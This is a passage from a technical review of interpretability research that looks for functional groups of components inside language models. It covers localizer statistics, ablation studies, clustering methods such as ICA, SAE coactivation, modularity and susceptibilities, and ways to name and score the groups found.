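AlKhamissi and colleagues checked this with new inputs that separate real words from grammar. Scrambled sentences contain real words but no grammar, and "Jabberwocky" sentences keep the grammar but replace the content words with made-up ones. The group's responses resembled those of the brain's language areas, which respond most to full sentences, less to scrambled or Jabberwocky sentences, and least to scrambled non-words. The group also responded more to ordinary language than to equations, C++ code or random characters. Randomly chosen components did not show this pattern.

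The two sets are still imperfectly matched. Language models split made-up words into more tokens than ordinary words, so the researchers cut every input off at twelve tokens. The shortened lists probably contain only a few made-up words each, split into unusual fragments. A component that tracks how predictable a text is could also pass, since the made-up words in a list give little help in predicting the next one.

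The other two localizers have more obvious weaknesses. One compares 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones, following studies of a brain network that is more active during difficult tasks of many kinds. The hard sums use numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones use numbers up to 20, so the localizer would select a component that responds to three-digit numbers even if it has nothing to do with difficulty.

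The last localizer is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want. It contrasts ten stories in which somebody holds an outdated belief with ten in which a photograph, map or book is out of date. Both sets require the reader to keep an old state of affairs apart from the current one, which makes the second set a clever control. However, a component that responds only to people and what they do would also pass.

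### Selection finds a group even in noise

Suppose that none of 100,000 components distinguishes the two sets. Each $t$ is then pure luck, and with plenty of inputs the values follow a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% are the 1,000 components with values above $z = 2.33$, and their average is

$$E[Z \mid Z > z] = \frac{\varphi(z)}{0.01} \approx \frac{0.0267}{0.01} = 2.67,$$

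where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at $z$. The group looks strongly selective on the data used to choose it. On fresh inputs, the same 1,000 components average about 0, because the luck that got them chosen doesn't carry over.

Selection also exaggerates real differences. A component's $t$ reflects both its true selectivity and chance, and ranking by $t$ favours components whose scores were raised by chance. Even a genuine group will therefore usually look weaker on new inputs. A chart of the group's response to the selection data can't show whether the group is genuine.

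### Groups for points of grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested real models for this kind of luck. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 points of English grammar. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. This is a much tighter control than a list of non-words, because vocabulary, length and subject matter hardly change. In each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the top 1% of residual stream entries for each point of grammar.

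The researchers built one group from half of the pairs and another from the other half. On average across the models, the two groups shared between 63% and 95% of their members, depending on the point of grammar. The researchers then repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of which they relabelled as ungrammatical. This time the two groups shared 1.03% of their members, almost exactly the 1% expected by chance, so the overlap between the real groups is clearly not due to luck.

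The BLiMP groups could still reflect quirks of the benchmark. Its sentences come from templates, so any accidental difference between good and bad sentences in one half will also appear in the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore built groups from three other collections of sentence pairs. These overlapped with the BLiMP groups significantly more than chance would predict, though far from completely.

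To test whether the models need these groups, the researchers selected components using 500 pairs, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the other 500. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed a random 1% of components. The loss varied widely between models, with Gemma-3-4B losing 20.91 points and DeepSeek-LLM-7B losing 0.76. Removing more reproducible groups did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing less reproducible ones.

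The advantage over random components also depends on how the ablation is done. When the top 5% of components were removed, the loss was 15.17 points for the selected groups and 12.72 for random ones, so most of the damage came from removing so much of the stream. When the top 1% were set to an average value instead of zero, the losses were 7.88 and 5.82 points. That value was a single average over all components in the model, which is often far from zero in GPT-2 XL, and this may explain why even random components did more damage. The evidence that these groups are reproducible is much stronger than the evidence that the models need them.

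Agreement is the matching of one word's form to another's, as between subject and verb ("the dogs bark"), determiner and noun ("these dogs"), or a pronoun like "herself" and the person it refers to. Groups for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their members with each other on average, but only 6% to 8% with groups for other points of grammar. Some traditional categories showed little overlap, such as quantifiers (words like "every" and "some"), where groups for different rules shared only about 2%.

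Agreement groups also overlapped between languages. In Gemma, the English and Russian agreement groups shared about 10% of their members, and the English and Chinese groups about 2%. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax tended to have more overlap in their subject–verb agreement groups, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real functional category for these models, but one of their controls makes this less certain. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule of grammar. Groups built from these pairs shared 13.33% of their members with the agreement groups. The researchers point out that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but it is also higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest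 of grammar. Some of the shared components may be responding to an unexpected word rather than to agreement.

### Language, arithmetic and false beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues located language-selective components in 18 models and ablated them in ten. They also ablated the arithmetic and theory-of-mind groups in ten models, all trained to follow instructions. They measured language ability with three standard benchmarks and tested the arithmetic group with MATH, a set of 4,914 four-choice mathematics questions. They tested the theory-of-mind group with ToMi, which consists of short stories in which somebody moves an object, each followed by a two-choice question. In the stories for the 231 false-belief questions, the relevant character was away when the object was moved.

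The average scores across ten models, calculated from the results for each model, are:

| Group removed (top 1%) | Test | Intact model | Group removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Three language benchmarks | 73.3% | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| Hard arithmetic | MATH | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Theory of mind | ToMi, false-belief questions | 61.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |

The language result is hard to dispute. Removing components from the language group hurt every model far more than removing random ones. Removing 0.125% of components lowered scores by 12 points on average, compared with 0.3 for random ones. The effect of removing the smallest groups varied between models. Removing 46 components lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points, while removing 163 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by less than two.

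The damage extended beyond language. Without its language group, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model in this state can't do any task presented in words, which for a language model means any task. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic. The group may be better described as components the model needs to process any kind of text.

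For arithmetic and theory of mind, the selected groups did only slightly more damage than random components. The researchers count three models with a specialised reasoning group and four with a specialised social one. Even these counts are uncertain, because several of the models could hardly do the tasks before the ablation, which left little ability for it to remove. Llama-2-13B, one of the three counted for reasoning, started at 29% on MATH, where guessing gives 25%. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 10% of the false-belief questions correctly but 93% of those in which the character saw the object move. A model that always named the object's current location would get roughly these scores.

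In other models, removing random components lowered scores more than removing the chosen ones. Qwen2.5-3B lost 35 points on false-belief questions when the researchers removed random components, but only 5 when they removed the theory-of-mind group.

### A larger test with stricter controls

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the arithmetic and theory-of-mind experiments on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The localizers, type of component and group size of 1% were the same as before. The researchers tested each group on three benchmarks instead of one, and compared it with 15 random draws and with the "bottom" 1%, the components with the lowest $t$-values.

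Removing the top components did not cause a significantly larger drop than the controls did on any benchmark. On MATH, removing the bottom components did significantly more damage than removing either the top or the random ones. Removing the arithmetic group did more damage on each of the three theory-of-mind benchmarks than removing the theory-of-mind group did. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that their results call the method into question.

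The result for the bottom components is less surprising than it sounds, because a very low $t$ means that a component responds more to the control set, not that it is the least activated, as Jamaa and colleagues describe it. For the arithmetic localizer, the control set is easy sums, and a model's mathematical performance may well depend on components that respond to those. Their published formula also keeps the signs of the activations. If they applied it as written, a component that becomes strongly negative on hard sums would rank at the bottom even though it is highly active. Components with a $t$ near zero would have been a more neutral comparison.

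This can't explain why the top components failed to stand out, because they did no better against random draws. Still, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the effects are equal. The statistical tests compared 11 models on four benchmarks and only 5 on the two that use images, so they could easily miss a difference that appears in only some models.

### What could explain the conflict

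The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the arithmetic and theory-of-mind groups do not reliably matter more than random components. The larger difference is between these groups and those for language and grammar, which did much more damage than random ones when disabled in most of the models tested.

Much of the trouble with theory of mind could come from using too few stories. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 components behave like the invented one described earlier, with an average of 1.8 on one set and 1.2 on the other, and that the rest are noise. With 240 inputs per set, the $t$-values of those 1,000 components cluster around 9.3, so they would make up almost all of the top 1%. With ten inputs per set, their $t$-values cluster around 1.9, and roughly three-quarters of the top 1% would be noise, so removing that group would be much like removing random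 components.

There is some evidence of this problem in real models. One of the extra collections that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used had only 40 sentence pairs. Groups built from its two halves agreed less with each other than with groups from BLiMP, which the researchers attributed to the small number of pairs. The ten stories are enough to find the theory-of-mind areas in a human brain, but a researcher studying a brain also knows roughly where to look.

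The number of inputs can't explain the weak results for arithmetic, which had 100 sums per set. The contrast is a more likely cause. It selects for large numbers as well as difficulty, and it covers only addition and subtraction, while MATH includes geometry and probability. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each grammar group on sentences from the same templates that produced it, which is a much easier test. The larger number of sums might also help explain why disabling the arithmetic group hurt theory-of-mind performance more than disabling the theory-of-mind group did, since more of the arithmetic group's members would be genuinely selective for something. If those members respond to difficulty in general, as the brain network does, they could matter for hard stories as well as hard sums.

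The scoring method also matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the likelihoods that the model gave to the possible answers. Even a badly damaged model gives one answer the highest likelihood, so it will score near chance if that answer is random. Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate the letter of its answer, which also requires it to follow the format and match letters to answers. Removing a group will lower the score if it disrupts these abilities. This extra damage could hide a real difference between groups, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because the theory-of-mind group barely beat random components even under likelihood scoring.

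Functions also differ in how widely a model uses them. A language model must process text at every token, so removing components that do this affects every question. Reasoning about beliefs matters at only a few points in a story, and answering correctly also requires reading and keeping track of objects. Both teams averaged activations over the whole prompt for these localizers, which mixes the points where beliefs matter with the rest of it. If the function uses few components, a fixed 1% will also include many unrelated ones.

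Finally, entries in the residual stream may be the wrong components for narrower functions, because each one mixes contributions from many layers. Jamaa and colleagues suggest looking inside the layers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did so in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* and found much clearer separation. They studied individual neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different correct answers.

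They also changed how neurons qualify for the group. A neuron's score on a pair is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \nabla_i \mathcal{L},$$

where the first factor is the difference in its activation between the two problems. The second, the gradient, estimates how much a small change in the neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A localizer uses only the first kind of information. As an invented example, a neuron whose activation differs by 3 but has a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.03, while one that differs by 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.2. If the two vary equally from input to input, a localizer would prefer the first neuron, even though the second has more effect on the answer.

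Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. Social reasoning neurons had the smallest effect, at 7.9 points within their domain and 2.0 outside it. These averages exclude the task used to select the neurons, so the drops don't come merely from testing the neurons on the problems used to select them.

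This makes it doubtful that reasoning and social inference are too diffuse to locate, but it doesn't show which change in method made the difference. Han and colleagues used neurons and selected them by their estimated effect, but they also had tighter controls and larger models, and they kept only problems that the model answered correctly in both versions. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since some of the models that Jamaa and colleagues tested were just as large. A direct comparison would rank the same neurons on the same problems, once by $t$ and once by attribution.

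## Finding groups first and naming them afterwards

Localizers and the attribution scores that Han and colleagues used can find groups only for functions that somebody has already thought of. To look for functions that nobody has listed, investigators first cluster components by a chosen measure of similarity, then work out what each cluster does and name it. Mixture-of-experts models come with built-in groups, called experts, but most experts serve several functions.

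Two components can be similar because they are active together, have similar connections, are needed for the same tasks, or respond alike to changes in the training data. Each kind of similarity can produce different clusters from the same network.

### Components that are active together

The simplest measure is correlation, which is high when two components' activations rise and fall together. But a component that serves two functions will correlate with two sets of partners, and ordinary clustering has to put it in one or the other. Independent component analysis (ICA), which neuroscientists use to find networks in brain scans, avoids this by treating every reading as a mixture:

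$$X = AS$$

$X$ holds the readings, with one row per component of the network and one column per token. $S$ has one row per hidden source, giving its strength at every token. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of source $j$ in component $i$. The "components" in the method's name are these sources, not parts of the network. Suppose a network component has weight 2 on a source that is active in code and weight 1 on a source that is active inside quotation marks. If each source has strength 1 when active, the component's reading is 2 in plain code, 1 in quoted prose and 3 in a quoted string inside code. The group for a source consists of the network components with the largest weights in its column of $A$, so one component can belong to several groups.

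The investigator knows neither $A$ nor $S$, and many different pairs would produce the same $X$. FastICA, a common algorithm, begins by whitening the readings, which means combining and rescaling them until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. This doesn't settle the matter, because rotating whitened readings leaves them uncorrelated. To choose a rotation, FastICA relies on the fact that a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a normal distribution than the signals themselves. It therefore looks for directions in which the readings are as far from normal as possible. If $z$ is the whitened reading at a token, it starts with some direction $w$ and repeats

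$$w \leftarrow E\big[z\, g(w^{\top} z)\big] - E\big[g'(w^{\top} z)\big]\, w, \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

until $w$ stops changing. $E$ is an average over tokens, and $g$ is a function such as tanh. The algorithm keeps the directions at right angles to each other, then undoes the whitening to obtain $A$.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to three language models. The signals they call neurons are the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. They pooled 100 samples each of news, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code, and extracted ten groups to serve as templates. They then ran ICA on new samples one at a time and counted the groups that resembled a template. A group qualified if the members it shared with a template made up more than 20% of all the distinct members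 in the two, so two groups of 100 had to share at least 34.

In GPT-2, nine of the ten templates reappeared in all four kinds of text. In Qwen2.5-3B, one template reappeared often in every kind of text, while two reappeared almost only in code, so they may represent functions specific to code. In ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three models, Liu and colleagues found only 19 matches. They suggest that functions are divided more finely in larger models, so ten groups per sample are too few. That is plausible, but the counts would be the same if the method produced less stable groups in larger models.

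In the GPT-2 counts, one template has 208 matches in encyclopaedia text, more than the 100 new samples, so some samples must have contained several groups that matched it. A few entries that vary much more than the rest could cause this, because they would have large weights in many columns of $A$.

Liu and colleagues also report that masking key groups, typically less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impairs a model. This is evidence that those groups matter, but a drop in overall performance doesn't show which function each one serves.

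Such groups can be useful without names. *FNF* tests whether one model derives from another by comparing how their groups' activity rises and falls over the same passages. It extracts 64 groups from each model, computes the rank correlation between every pair of groups across the two models, averages each pair's correlation over the passages, and reports the highest average. Llama-2-7B and its chat version score 0.949. Chance will somewhat inflate the highest of 4,096 averages, so the score means little without the corresponding figure for unrelated models. Still, a value this high suggests that at least one group behaves almost the same after fine-tuning.

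### SAE latents that are active together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google with an SAE for every layer. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and keep every latent that is among the five most active in its layer at any token.
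2. Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Drop latents that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus, as well as latents left without links.
4. Treat each set of latents that is still linked together as a group.

The 0.9 threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the prompts are short. If two latents are active only on the word "China", their correlation is close to 1 whatever they represent. At this stage, a group is a set of latents that are active at the same places in one prompt.

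The researchers then ablated each group and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city", the word "love" with "translate into French", or the verb "break" with "past tense". Only two or three groups per prompt usually had a large effect. Asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so it still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. Without the capital-city group, its top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all at 12% or less.

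To steer the model, Deng and colleagues ablated the group for something in the prompt and amplified the group for something else, raising each latent in the second group by a fraction of its highest recorded activation. They counted the steering as successful when the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified group. The prompts were worded differently from those used to find the groups.

| What the researchers replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
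|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The last row shows that groups can be combined. When the researchers replaced the China group with the Nigeria group and the currency group with the capital city group, the model answered a question about China's currency with "Abuja" at 70% probability. Success rates on country facts fell to 83%, 83% and 75% when they used only the most influential latent from each group, so the other latents also contribute.

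The results for verb forms were poor. When the researchers replaced only the relation, the model never switched to a synonym, an antonym or a past tense. When they replaced the verb as well, it gave a correct synonym only 2% of the time. Ablating the verb groups also reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, including questions about countries. By contrast, ablating the country groups left the answers about other countries intact and lowered translation accuracy by only 7 points.

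The success rates apply to groups that Deng and colleagues chose by hand, partly because removing them changed the answer in the expected way. They therefore show that clustering can produce groups that work as building blocks, but not how often it would do so without manual selection. The filter in step 3 also excludes any function that the model uses constantly. When the researchers ablated the frequently active latents in early experiments, the model produced incoherent text, so the filter probably excludes important functions.

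In an earlier study, *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped latents over much longer stretches of text and found much broader groups. They ran 50,000 documents through the same model and recorded which latents in one layer were active in each block of 256 tokens. They measured similarity with the phi coefficient, which is ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no records. With two clusters, the algorithm separated latents active in code and mathematics from latents active in English text. With three, it split the English cluster roughly into short messages and dialogue, and long scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these clusters lobes, after the lobes of the brain. Two latents that share nothing except being active in computer programs will fall in the same lobe, because 256 tokens is long enough to capture the kind of document but too long to isolate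 an operation such as closing a bracket.

### Shared connections and shared use

Some earlier researchers looked for groups in the weights, without running any inputs. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) summarises this work. Watanabe and colleagues clustered units (neurons) with similar incoming and outgoing weights, while others looked for sets of units with many connections inside the set and few outside it. One advantage is that the results don't depend on which texts are chosen. However, Lange and colleagues cite an experiment in which two parts of a network did not always process different information, even when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

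A common score for such clusterings is modularity:

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the share of all connection strength that lies inside cluster $c$, and $a_c$ is the share of all connection ends that belong to its members. If connections formed at random, $e_c$ would be about $a_c^2$, so $Q$ measures how much more connection strength lies inside the clusters than expected by chance. Suppose two clusters each contain 45% of the connection strength and the remaining 10% runs between them. Each cluster has half of the connection ends, so $Q = 2 \times (0.45 - 0.25) = 0.4$. Putting everything into one cluster gives $Q = 1 - 1 = 0$.

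The same score works for any measure of similarity. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, applied it to shared use, meaning the extent to which the same skills rely on two parts of a model. Their parts, called modules, are whole weight matrices in Llama 2 and two of its relatives. They first had ChatGPT list the skills needed to answer questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each module survived. Multiplying the two tables gives an estimate $B_{ik}$ of how far skill $i$ relies on module $k$, and the similarity between modules $k$ and $l$ is

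$$P_{kl} = \sum_i B_{ik}\, B_{il}.$$

The researchers clustered the modules with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for a clustering with high modularity. They clustered the skills in the same way, treating two skills as similar if they rely on the same modules.

They compared the skill clusters with standard cognitive categories, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The comparison used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two clusterings are identical and averages about 0 when they agree only by chance. The clusters did not match the categories, and changing the amount of pruning or the model did not improve the match. The module clusters differed significantly from each other in the mix of skills they served, but each mix included skills from several categories.

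Another experiment raises doubts about the module clusters. Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the modules in the cluster that matched a set of skills. This was not clearly more accurate than fine-tuning the same number of random modules, and fine-tuning all the modules worked best. They conclude that skills in these models are widely distributed. Their measurements may also be too coarse to detect more localized skills. A whole weight matrix serves many functions, and a module that survives pruning on every dataset will have a high $P_{kl}$ with every other such module, even if the two do unrelated work. The skill lists are also limited because ChatGPT guessed which skills each question requires, and a language model may answer the question in some other way.

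### Shared responses to changes in the data

Susceptibilities come from statistical physics, where researchers infer a material's structure from its response to small disturbances. For a language model, the disturbance is a change in the training data. An attention head's susceptibility measures how much the head would adjust if the data contained slightly more cases in which token $y$ follows context $x$.

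Retraining the model for every such change would be impractical. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, show that the same quantity can be calculated from small random changes to the weights of the existing model. For a part $C$ of the network, it is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

$w$ is a random setting of the weights close to the trained one, and settings with a higher loss are less likely. $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on this one prediction, $-\log p(y \mid x, w)$, and $L(w)$ is the average loss over all the data. $\phi_C(w)$ is the rise in average loss when only the weights in $C$ change. The formula works because adding cases where $y$ follows $x$ to the data makes the settings that predict them well slightly more likely, which shifts the average of $\phi_C$ towards its value in those settings.

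After an average is subtracted, the sign of a susceptibility also suggests whether a head helps or hinders a prediction. For the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", the susceptibility is negative if the changes to a head that hurt the model overall also tend to make this "cat" less likely. The head then probably helps to predict it. If those changes tend to make this "cat" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head probably works against it.

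Baker and colleagues tested the method on a model whose main functions were already known. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no feed-forward blocks. Earlier ablations had identified five heads as the circuit for induction, which means repeating a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The researchers built a table with a row for each of many thousands of tokens in context and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most.

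Almost all the variation (95% in the first layer and 99% in the second) lay along a direction that was nearly the same for every head. The second direction accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but its weights were positive on exactly the five induction heads and negative on the other eleven. If the signs were random, a perfect split would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts. The pattern also held in three other models trained from different random starting points.

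This is strong evidence that the method can recover a real group, but the researchers knew which heads to look for. Someone who didn't know would have had to decide to examine a direction that accounted for under 2% of the variation, and to divide the heads by the sign of their weights. A third direction seemed related to bracket matching, though less clearly.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted the rows of such a table for the same model at several stages of training. A set of spaces and line breaks separated from the main body of points, and the researchers linked it to counting spaces, a function nobody had noticed in this model. They warn that the plotting method, UMAP, can distort distances and densities, so they relied only on large features that they could also confirm in the original data.

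Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to a somewhat larger model, Pythia-14M, and calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context. They linked each token to those with the most similar responses across the heads, then looked for sets of tokens with low conductance:

$$\mathrm{conductance}(S) = \frac{\text{total weight of links leaving } S}{\text{total weight of links attached to members of } S}$$

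The algorithm starts from one token and ranks the others by how easily a random walk along the links reaches them. It goes down the ranking, finds the cutoff that gives the set of tokens with the lowest conductance, and keeps that set if its conductance is low enough. It then removes those tokens and starts again from another token.

This produced 510 clusters, many of which separate identical tokens by their use. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for formatting fall in different clusters, as do the opening brackets in "f(x)" and "(a)". Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

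These clusters group tokens rather than components, so they are a list of candidate functions. To group the components, an investigator would still have to find the heads that respond unusually to each cluster. The list seems sound, since 50.8% of the clusters matched a latent from SAEs trained on a larger model in the same family, and the clusters remained recognisable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, clustering the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters, even though larger models presumably have more functions. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the estimates become noisier as the number of weights grows. The method also requires separate sampling for each head, so it takes a lot of compute for large models.

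### What drives a unit and what it affects

In a network that reads handwritten digits, two units might both respond to a closed loop, but one makes the answer "6" more likely and the other makes "9" more likely. The same feature activates both units, but their effects differ. A third unit might respond to a straight stroke and also make "9" more likely, so it would resemble the second unit only in its effect.

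Lange and colleagues tested how much this difference matters in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They call similarity in what drives two units upstream, and similarity in what the units affect downstream. One of their upstream measures is the size of the covariance between two units' activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ across inputs. One of their downstream measures is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \left| \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{o} \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i} \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j} \right|,$$

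where $k$ runs over $K$ inputs and $o$ over the ten outputs $y_o$, one for each digit. It is large when small changes to the two units consistently move the outputs in the same direction, or consistently in opposite directions. The researchers used eight measures in total, four of each type, and clustered each hidden layer by maximising $Q$.

Clusters from different upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did clusters from different downstream measures. There was little agreement between the two types, although the measures had been expected to give broadly consistent results. Since the units and the clustering algorithm were the same, the disagreement comes from the definition of similarity. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it can't be a sign of learned functions.

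Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may not divide naturally into separate functions. Nobody has shown that the disagreement is as large in language models, but we can't safely assume that it disappears there, because Sharma and colleagues' bracket networks carried information about depth that they apparently didn't need. A cluster built from shared activity is therefore evidence about what its members respond to, and experimenters have to test separately whether those members have a common effect. Deng and colleagues did this by forming groups from activity and then ranking them by ablation.

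The right similarity depends on what the investigator wants to know:

| Question | Suitable similarity | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of work does this text call for? | Shared activity | Functions that always occur together end up in one group |
| What could be removed or changed to alter a behaviour? | Shared effect on the output | Backup components look unimportant |
| Which patterns in the training data has the model learned to handle? | Susceptibilities | The estimates are costly, and the evidence comes from small models |
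| Which parts of the network are wired separately? | Shared connections | Separately wired parts may do the same work |

### How many groups to look for

Every clustering method has a setting that controls the number of groups. Li and colleagues chose two or three clusters and Liu and colleagues chose ten, so these counts are not findings. Deng and colleagues set a correlation threshold instead, and Gordon and colleagues set a limit on conductance. Raising the correlation threshold splits groups, and relaxing the conductance limit allows groups that are less clearly separated.

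Maximising $Q$ seems to avoid the problem because the best clustering determines its own number of clusters. In the networks that Lange and colleagues studied, it rarely divided 64 units into more than six. But $Q$ has a built-in preference about size. Merging clusters 1 and 2 changes it by

$$\Delta Q = 2\,(e_{12} - a_1 a_2),$$

where $e_{12}$ is half the share of connection strength that runs between them. Suppose a large model has 1,000 equally sized groups, so that each $a_c$ is 0.001. Merging two of them raises $Q$ whenever more than a thousandth of one group's connections lead to the other. A small function with even a weak link to a neighbour will therefore tend to disappear into it.

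A high $Q$ doesn't guarantee separate functions either. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, raised $Q$ sharply. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another.

There may be no single correct number of groups, because functions contain narrower functions. "Writing code" includes "closing brackets", and both can be useful groups. Clustering at several settings and keeping the groups that recur in fresh data is more informative than choosing one setting. Recurrence can be checked with the kind of split-half test that Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied to groups for grammar. Running the procedure on an untrained network is a further check, since an algorithm can return clusters even when the network has learned nothing.

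### Giving a group its name

Investigators usually name a group by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. This can produce a label that doesn't fit most of the group's activity. In an invented example, the 20 strongest examples for a group are all citations of legal cases, so the investigator labels it "legal citations". But the group is active on 50,000 tokens, and in a random sample of 200 of them, only 30 belong to citations. The label doesn't fit the other 85% of the sample.

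Combining existing labels for individual latents isn't reliable either. Deng and colleagues looked up each latent's description, which a language model had written from texts that activate the latent. In the groups found with prompts about Spain, no latent's description mentioned Spain. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages included latents described as being about programming. Searching the descriptions for keywords would have missed groups that worked well in the steering experiments.

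Even a label that fits the prompts can be too specific. When the researchers amplified their group for the verb "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model produced "sought" in one case and "slid" in another. They suggest that the group may represent words beginning with "s". The prompts that produced the group could not distinguish between these two labels, because "sink" fits both.

A better procedure is to draw examples at random from the whole range of the group's activity, including texts on which it is inactive, and compare how often a pattern appears in them with its background rate. If half of a group's strongest examples are the beginnings of words, that means little when half of all tokens are. Baker and colleagues report background rates for this reason, but they counted only six patterns chosen in advance, so they could not have accurately named a function outside that list.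 Gordon and colleagues had a language model propose labels for their clusters and reviewed them by hand. They then examined 30 randomly chosen clusters in more detail, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

A group's label should also match the kind of similarity used to form the group. Clustering by shared activity supports a label such as "active on questions about China". A label such as "supplies the country when the model answers" is a claim about the output, and supporting it requires ablation and steering like that done by Deng and colleagues.

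## Turning component readings into an activity score

The members of a named group produce a list of readings at every token, and an investigator has to turn that list into one number, the group's activity score. Several reasonable methods exist, but they can rank the same groups in opposite orders because some measure how strongly a group responds and others measure how much the output depends on it.

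### Six candidate scores

Let $G$ be a group with $\lvert G \rvert$ members, and let $a_i$ be the activation of member $i$ at one token.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members active | $\frac{1}{\lvert G \rvert}\sum_{i \in G} \mathbf{1}[a_i > \theta_i]$ | How much of the group is on? |
| Mean standardised activation | $\frac{1}{\lvert G \rvert}\sum_{i \in G} \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$ | How unusual is this much activity? |
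| Size of the summed contribution | $\big\lVert \sum_{i \in G} a_i \vec{d}_i \big\rVert$ | How much does the group add to the residual stream? |
| Gradient-based attribution | $\sum_{i \in G} (a_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$ | Roughly how much does the output owe to the group? |
| Loss when the group is ablated | $L(x;\, G \text{ removed}) - L(x)$ | How much worse is the prediction without the group? |
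| Total causal importance | $\sum_{i \in G} g_i$ | About how many members does the output need? |

In the first row, $\theta_i$ is a threshold, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the member's average and standard deviation over a baseline set of inputs. $\vec{d}_i$ is the direction in which the member writes to the stream. $F$ is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next token, and $b_i$ is the value that stands for "inactive". $L$ is the model's loss on the input $x$.

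The third score adds the contributions before measuring their length because they can cancel. For example, if two neurons write 5 and −5 along the same direction, their contributions sum to zero. For an attention head, the output vector replaces $a_i \vec{d}_i$. The last score is defined only for parameter subcomponents. Their causal importances $g_i$ are mostly close to 0 or 1, so the total is roughly the number of subcomponents with importance near 1.

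### Responding and being needed

Bushnaq and colleagues use two definitions of "active" for the same subcomponent. One is its causal importance $g_c$. The other, which they call the subcomponent activation, is

$$a_c = \lVert \vec{u}_c \rVert \,(\vec{v}_c \cdot x),$$

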